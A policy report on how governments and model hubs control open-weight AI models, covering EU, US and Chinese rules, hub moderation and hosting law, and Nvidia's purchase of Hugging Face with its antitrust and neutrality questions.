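The Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are strongest before a release. A company that sells services in Europe has a lot to lose from a fine, so it will probably do the tests. A withdrawal order issued after release wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded. The Commission would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no customers, staff or property in Europe.

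### American policy up to the 2026 letter

The United States has no comparable law on open models, and its government has mostly encouraged them. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

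In January 2025 the department restricted exports of model weights, but only for closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published ones. Restricting those would have achieved little, since foreigners could download better models. The Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

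President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported openness more strongly. It argued that American open models could become worldwide standards, promised researchers better access to computing power, and left developers to decide whether to release their models.

A year later the most widely used open models were Chinese, and people in the industry feared that the government would ban them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that several industry leaders spoke out against a ban. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided explicitly opposing one but said that having more models was good.

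On 24 July 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that:

- start-ups and public institutions can build on open models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task;
- competition keeps the gains from AI from going to a few companies;
- customers keep control of their data and can't get locked in to one supplier;
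- defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use;
- outsiders can find flaws in open models that they would miss in closed ones.

The signatories admitted that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They asked the government to expand access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also wanted it to address unlawful copying with targeted rules that don't restrict ordinary distillation.

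*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that later signatories, including OpenAI, brought the total to 235. Willison read the letter as an argument against restricting open models on safety grounds. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that run open models, so such restrictions would cost them money. CrowdStrike also signed, despite its earlier findings about insecure code from DeepSeek-R1.

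The letter never mentions China, and much of it doesn't address a ban on Chinese models alone, which would leave every American open model legal. The point about competition does apply to such a ban, because most of the cheap competition for American closed models comes from China. The point about defenders is weaker than it sounds, because an open release gives attackers the same model on the same day and so helps defenders only if they put it to use faster.

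*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, an August 2026 Brookings commentary, argues that US rules penalising open models would leave other countries to lead in them.

### The case for restricting Chinese models

Two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, make the fullest case for restriction in a report of 20 November 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The chairmen believe Chinese models are spreading in the same way, through a state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent. They add that much of China's progress rests on capabilities taken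 from American models, and that ordinary tests may miss dangerous behaviour.

The report recommends banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. It also recommends stopping organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The chairmen don't propose banning private companies from downloading Chinese models.

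In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, the security writer Tom Uren (2026) found the report vague about the actual security risks. He objected that its warning that tests may miss problems applies to any AI system, wherever it comes from. The companies' answers to the committees reassured him. DoorDash, a delivery company, said it treats a model's outputs as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and checks files against their hashes. But Uren agreed with the chairmen about dependence, and thought their best idea was to build competitive American open models.

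The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A phone network needs spare parts and software updates from its supplier for years, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. A company can also usually replace a model far more cheaply than a carrier can replace its masts. But a user who wants newer versions still depends on the developer, and nobody can prove that a model has no backdoor. These risks are a stronger reason to keep Chinese models out of a power station's control system than out of a delivery company's customer service.

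### What Washington has done since

By autumn 2026 the American government had taken no punitive action against Chinese developers over distillation. Some people expected the Commerce Department to respond to the allegations by adding developers of open models to its Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies can't supply without a licence. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that it had not done so as of mid-October. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology but wouldn't by itself stop Americans from downloading models it has already published. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans can still download its GLM-5.2 model.

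Officials have also discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites three people who describe the plan as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions. The rental company Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, would be affected. Disclosure would at least give a better idea of how many companies use these models, since nobody can count those that run downloaded models privately. The government would also have to disclose its use, because one of its websites used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

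A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Democrats then won both houses in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the direction of AI policy is still unclear. Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships in January, so others will decide what happens to their recommendations.

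State rules mainly cover government devices and the largest developers. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in early 2025. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents, whether or not they release the weights.

### China may license its strongest open models

China's government encourages open release. The "AI Plus" plan that its cabinet issued in August 2025 supports open-source communities and suggests that universities count students' contributions towards their degrees. When the United States threatened sanctions, China's commerce ministry defended the country's developers and pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked to keep access to Chinese models.

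On 16 October 2026 the same ministry proposed export controls that could affect the largest of these models. A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain public measures.

No released Chinese model had met the first test by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four models had met the second test, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, would also meet it. The third test is the broadest, because the draft names no ranking body and a model could qualify on a single measure, such as how often people use it.

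The draft exempts technology that is already public, so people can go on using and sharing Kimi K3. It also promises easier procedures for new open releases, such as automatic licences. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, describes this as "immediate approval upon filing".

The promise is less secure than it sounds. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) points out that an unpublished model isn't "already public", so its developer would have to use the licensing procedure, which the ministry hasn't yet defined. Large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and offered as services couldn't be exported at all. Even if officials approve every application at first, they could refuse later ones.

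The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quotes a consultant who sees a signal that Beijing is protecting industries where China is gaining a lead. Both motives are plausible, because the draft bans exports of certain AI tools for writing malicious code but also covers chip design and solar panels.

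Developers already have to register exports of the listed technologies, which requires a filing but not approval. It isn't clear whether this covers publishing weights on a hub. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. Until the controls become final, developers have a reason to publish large models quickly. Afterwards, some may design models with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

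### What the hubs forbid

Hugging Face's content policy bans illegal material, sexual content involving children, sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows, and malware. It allows other adult content if the uploader labels it. It doesn't ban models merely because they don't refuse requests, so researchers could find thousands of uncensored ones on the Hub.

Hugging Face doesn't review each model before it goes online. Users can report a repository or open a public discussion with its owner. Staff may then ask for changes, add a warning label, gate the repository or take it down. In 2022 they disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model a YouTuber had trained on posts from a forum notorious for racism.

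Civitai used to allow models of real people as long as users didn't make sexual pictures with them. Oxford researchers counted thousands of deepfake models on the site, all from that period. In May 2025, Civitai's card payment processor stopped working with it because of its explicit AI-generated content. Days later, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies.

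In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to an archive on Hugging Face. The models were still easier to remove from there than from thousands of private computers, and people who didn't know about the archive would have had trouble finding them.

### What the law requires of hosts

American law regulates sexual images published without consent much more than the models that produce them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. A woman who finds an adapter trained on her face could demand the removal of sexual sample images from its page, but the Act doesn't appear to give her a right to have the adapter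 removed, because a model file isn't an image.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers all content that is illegal under EU or national law, which could include a model if distributing it is illegal. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but must act quickly once it does. It must also give people a way to report illegal content and explain its decisions to the uploader. Stricter duties, such as yearly risk assessments, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face reported 18 million users worldwide in September 2026, although the legal count also includes visitors without an account. Hubs don't take on the AI Act's duties for other people's models, because the Commission treats the developer who uploads a model as its provider.

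Britain has gone further in targeting models themselves. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of possessing or distributing an AI tool designed to make sexual images of children. A host that learns it has such a model can't argue that only the images are illegal. Britain's Online Safety Act also puts duties on sites that host user content, and Civitai blocked British visitors in July 2025 rather than comply. Visitors can get around the block with a virtual private network, which hides their location.

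### Which controls still work after copies spread

Governments and hubs can intervene at four points in a model's life, but only two of them affect copies that people already have.

| Point of control | Example | Effect on new models | Effect on existing copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | American limits on remote access to chips | slows the largest ones | none |
| Release | EU duties, China's proposed licences | can delay or prevent publication | none |
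| Hosting | Civitai's ban on models of real people | makes them harder to find | removes public copies only |
| Use | bans in government systems, laws against sexual deepfakes | covers every model | covers every copy |

Controls on training work best against models that need huge amounts of computing power. The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 processors. With that many, a company as efficient as DeepSeek could still train another DeepSeek-V3 in five months, but a model that needs six times the computing power, like the largest Chinese ones, would take almost two and a half years. VOA reports that some operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain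 permission, and that officials will decide case by case. Chinese developers can also train on chips in China, and the rule does nothing about fine-tuning, which needs far less computing power.

Controls at release are a government's last chance to keep a dangerous model from the public. They are useful only if someone tests the model thoroughly beforehand, including versions with the safeguards removed. They also depend on similar rules in other countries, because a user in Paris can download a model published in Beijing.

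A government can order a company to suspend access to a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to do this for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and most of the world couldn't use them for about three weeks, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. No government could do this to GLM-5.2, which was released with open weights the same month. This is reassuring for countries that fear losing access, but it also means that governments couldn't cut off access if the model turned out to be dangerous.

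Removing a model from a hub limits its use even when copies exist elsewhere, because most people take what they can easily find. Three accounts made about half of the repackaged uncensored models on the Hub, so acting against a few uploaders could disrupt much of the supply. A determined attacker would still find a copy, so hosting rules are more useful against harassment by ordinary users than against spies or professional criminals.

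Laws on how models are used apply wherever someone got the model. They work well for organisations that auditors can inspect, such as government agencies and power companies. The police usually can't act against an individual until that person publishes an illegal picture or attacks a network, and the culprit may live abroad.

Most users of a model as large as GLM-5.2 run it through a cloud company, which can watch for misuse and close accounts. Governments could require cloud companies to do this for the most capable open models, much as banks have to check their customers. Such a rule wouldn't reach the largest criminal groups or foreign states, which can buy their own servers. It also wouldn't help against image generators and small uncensored models, which run on home computers.

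## What changes if Nvidia owns the main repository?

Most people use models that are easy to find, so whoever runs the Hub has some influence over which models people choose and which chips they run them on. On 2 September 2026, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, signed an agreement to buy Hugging Face, and it announced the deal the next day. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

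### The deal and its review

Huang put the price at $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion goes to shareholders and up to $1 billion to staff who stay, according to 赖's Chinese news report *英伟达抛千亿收购，中国会出手吗？* (2026). The total is nearly three times the company's 2023 valuation. In 2025, Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Some of the money will go to Nvidia's competitors, because AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all backed Hugging Face's last funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).

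Huang promised that the Hub would stay open to models from every developer and that users would choose their own clouds and chips. They won't need Nvidia hardware to build on the Hub or deploy models through it. But Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Colette Kress is interim chief executive, and the board has hired a search firm to find a permanent successor, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge*. That successor will have to decide how to keep Huang's promises. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company would go on supporting open-source AI, and that the expected closing date hasn't changed.

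The US Justice Department is looking into the deal. Two people told Reuters, in a 28 October report carried by NDTV, that officials had asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", how Nvidia might use the Hub to harm rivals, and who Hugging Face's competitors are. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. The department routinely asks such questions about large mergers, so they don't mean that it will try to block this one.

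It has also been investigating Nvidia's general conduct for years, including pressure on customers and Nvidia's earlier purchases of companies such as SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. In November Semafor reported an antitrust investigation of Nvidia without saying what it covers, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. This may be the same investigation.

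Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) predicted serious concern from EU regulators, but neither the European Commission nor China's regulator appears to have opened a formal review by late November. Hugging Face is probably too small to trigger an EU review automatically, because at least two of the merging companies must each have EU sales above €100 million. A national authority can still refer a deal to the Commission, as Italy did in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for managing AI chips. The Commission approved that purchase.

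Nvidia gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after regulators in the United States, Britain, the EU and China opposed it. Arm licensed its designs to hundreds of competing companies, which feared that Nvidia would stop treating them equally and would see their confidential plans. 赖 argues that Hugging Face raises the same problem of neutrality. But anyone can copy most of the Hub's files, whereas chip makers need a licence to copy Arm's designs.

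### How a free hub earns money

Hugging Face lets people publish and download public models for free. It earns money by charging companies for private storage, control over what each employee can see, and processors to run models on. Some of these customers are chip makers.

The $150 million that some accounts give as Hugging Face's 2025 revenue seems to describe a later period. Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says $12.9B Is What It Took To Close The Deal* traces the figure to an August 2026 report in The Information about annualised revenue, which normally means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Nvidia is paying about 86 times that. Divided among the 200,000 companies on the Hub, the revenue would average $750 a year each, so most of them probably pay nothing.

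Storing the Hub costs less than its size suggests. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, close to what large cloud companies charge, the nearly two petabytes that Hugging Face gave Ai2 would cost about $480,000 a year. If the whole Hub took up 100 petabytes, storing it would cost $24 million a year, or 16 per cent of Hugging Face's revenue. Downloads add to the bill. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is about 90 megabytes and had 1.55 billion recorded downloads in seven months. Even if every download had transferred the whole file, the total would have been only about $1.4 million at one cent per gigabyte.

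Hugging Face had about 250 employees in 2025. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost $63 million a year, so staff and storage together would use less than 60 per cent of revenue. The rest has to cover downloads, security and the processors that Hugging Face rents out, and this estimate can't show whether anything is left over. Observer's *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down* (2026) reports that Delangue told a reporter in June that the company had covered its own costs since 2023. So an independent Hub could probably have carried on at about its current size.

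Delangue gave growth as his reason for selling, saying that open-source AI had reached a turning point and needed more resources. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a goal of 100 million users, up from 18 million. If storage grew in proportion, it would cost about $130 million a year, nearly as much as the company now earns. Without the sale, Hugging Face would have had to charge more people, limit free storage or find new investors. The July intrusion had also shown that the company needed better security.

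Nvidia can easily afford all this. *Nvidia interim CEO says 'we’ve got this' as company looks to future* (Revell, 2026) reports that Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate, it takes in Hugging Face's annual revenue in less than three hours. Free hosting would be less at risk from a lack of money, but it would depend on Nvidia continuing to find the Hub useful.

### Favouring Nvidia without closing anything

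Nvidia could keep every promise in Huang's announcement and still make the Hub worse for its rivals. The announcement rules out requiring Nvidia hardware but doesn't mention search rankings, default settings or who may see the Hub's records.

**Default settings.** A model's page on the Hub offers sample code and buttons to run it on rented processors. Most people accept the defaults. If the default for GLM-5.2 were the 4-bit version that runs only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, someone with AMD processors would have to look for another version. Nvidia has also guaranteed computing deals for some of its customers, and Fortune suggests that the Hub could help it find users for capacity that nobody else wants.

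**Search ranking.** Nvidia publishes more than 500 of its own models on the Hub. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says Nvidia is also in talks to buy or invest further in Reflection AI, another developer of open models. A small change to the ranking could move these models above Qwen's. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that such a change was meant to favor Nvidia, because the owner of any search system has to adjust it often, usually for good reasons.

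**Speed of support.** Hugging Face's engineers adapt its software library to each important new model. Interest in a new model lasts about six weeks on average. If the model worked on Nvidia's chips on the first day and on AMD's three weeks later, the engineers could truthfully say that they support both companies' chips, but AMD's customers would miss half of that period, including the peak.

If Nvidia owned the Hub, it could see private information about its rivals and their customers. The Hub's internal logs are detailed enough that Longpre and colleagues used them to count individual users. Nvidia could see which companies have started downloading models prepared for AMD or Intel chips, and its sales staff could then offer those companies a discount. Developers also upload new models to private repositories before launch, so Nvidia could learn the size and design of a rival's model in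 advance.

Rivals may leave even if Nvidia does none of this. OpenAI decided to cut off the programming tool Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company, because OpenAI couldn't be sure the new owner would respect their contract. Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips, could decide that keeping unreleased work on a site owned by Nvidia is an unnecessary risk.

Chinese developers also worry that their models could be removed from the Hub, their main route to foreign users. 赖 writes that they made about 41 per cent of the Hub's models, but seems to have misread Hugging Face's figure for downloads. Washington could already order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Chinese models. Nvidia might give in more readily to informal pressure because it also needs export licences for its chips. But it has no commercial reason to want such a ban. According to The Energy Mag's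 *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, Nvidia warned that government restrictions on open-source AI and Chinese models could harm the business.

### Why Nvidia might leave the Hub alone

Nvidia earns more when people use more AI, whoever made the model. Suppose it has 80 per cent of a chip market worth $100 billion. If popular open models make the market grow by 10 per cent, Nvidia gains $8 billion. If it uses the Hub to take a tenth of its rivals' sales, it gains $2 billion and may drive away some of the developers who make the Hub valuable. On these numbers, Nvidia gains more from a neutral Hub that helps the market grow than from a biased one that only takes sales from rivals.

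This is a good reason to expect Nvidia to keep the Hub open and free, and to keep Chinese models on it. It is a weaker reason to expect Nvidia to treat rivals' chips equally, because mildly favouring its own chips might not slow the Hub's growth at all. Nvidia could then have both the $8 billion and the $2 billion. Its incentives would also change if AMD's or Google's chips became a serious threat.

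Huang's promises would be more reliable if a regulator made them binding as a condition of approval. The regulator could require Nvidia's sales staff to be kept away from the Hub's logs, Hugging Face to publish its ranking rules, and rival chip makers to get the same early access to new models as Nvidia's engineers. An outside monitor could check access to the logs and models fairly easily. Ranking would be harder to check, since the monitor would have to judge whether each ranking change had a good reason.

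### What happened to GitHub

Microsoft announced in 2018 that it would buy GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, for $7.5 billion. Programmers had similar fears, and some moved their projects to a rival, GitLab. The European Commission approved the purchase without conditions. It reasoned that Microsoft had no incentive to make GitHub less open, because programmers would switch to another site.

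On the whole, GitHub did well. It had about 28 million users when Microsoft announced the deal and more than 100 million by early 2023. GitHub had charged for private repositories, but in 2019 Microsoft made them free for small teams. People still use GitHub to build software for Amazon's and Google's clouds, which compete with Microsoft's Azure.

Some of the fears came true, but slowly. Before the purchase closed, GitHub's future chief executive said GitHub would keep developing its code editor, Atom, alongside Microsoft's competing editor. GitHub shut Atom down in 2022. In 2021 it launched Copilot, an AI programming assistant trained on public code, including code from GitHub, and some of the programmers who wrote that code sued. In 2025 GitHub's chief executive announced his departure, and Microsoft moved the company into its AI division without naming a successor. 赖 adds that Microsoft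 brought its cloud service, Azure, into GitHub, and that some people expect Nvidia to steer the Hub's users towards its own cloud service in the same way.

The comparison with Microsoft's ownership of GitHub is fairly reassuring about access but less so about independence. Nvidia also has more opportunity to favour itself than Microsoft did. Most source code on GitHub runs on any company's servers, so it mattered little that Microsoft owned a cloud. A model's speed, however, depends heavily on how well its software suits a particular chip. Nvidia also already leads the chip market, whereas Microsoft's cloud, Azure, was well behind Amazon's in 2018.

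### Could users move elsewhere?

Storing a copy of the models that people use would cost about $320,000 a year, which a group of universities could pay. About 44,000 models account for 99.2 per cent of the Hub's downloads. At an assumed average of 30 GB each, they would take up 1.3 petabytes, less storage than Hugging Face gives Ai2 alone. Serving billions of downloads would cost much more.

Users could switch easily too. The Hub is blocked in China, and many programmers there download its models from a mirror, a site that passes on copies of the same files. They only have to change the web address that Hugging Face's software contacts, which is a single setting. vLLM has a similar setting for downloading models from Alibaba's ModelScope. ModelScope is the most complete alternative to the Hub, but a European hospital that distrusts Nvidia may not feel safer relying on a Chinese company.

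A mirror couldn't legally copy everything, because many popular models have no stated licence. Copying only the model files would also leave out much of what makes the Hub useful.

| What the Hub holds | What happens in a move |
|---|---|
| Public weights, model cards and version history | anyone can copy them if the licence allows |
| Private repositories | only people with access can copy them |
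| Links in papers and programs | they still lead to the old site |
| Download counts and likes | they start again from zero |
| Family trees | the labels survive, but the parent models may be missing |
| Account names | a stranger may register them first |

The last row is a security problem. On a new hub, anyone could open an account called Qwen and upload altered weights, and there would be no download history or likes to help a newcomer tell the real account from the fake. Users could compare a file's hash with the one on the original Hub, but few people do. A new hub would need to verify the best-known developers before it opened.

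The greater difficulty is getting everyone to move at once, because developers and users each go where the other already is. The Commission was right that programmers could leave GitHub, but most stayed. Leaving GitHub was also easier than leaving the Hub would be, because every full copy of a code project includes its history and takes up little space. Slightly biased defaults on the Hub therefore probably wouldn't make many people leave.

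Developers can become less dependent on the Hub without leaving it. Meta put Muse Spark Open on four companies' sites at launch, and smaller developers could upload each release to a second hub at little extra cost. If they also signed the files, users could check that a copy from any site was authentic. Nvidia would then have a reason to treat rivals fairly, since the rivals' users could find the same models elsewhere on release day.
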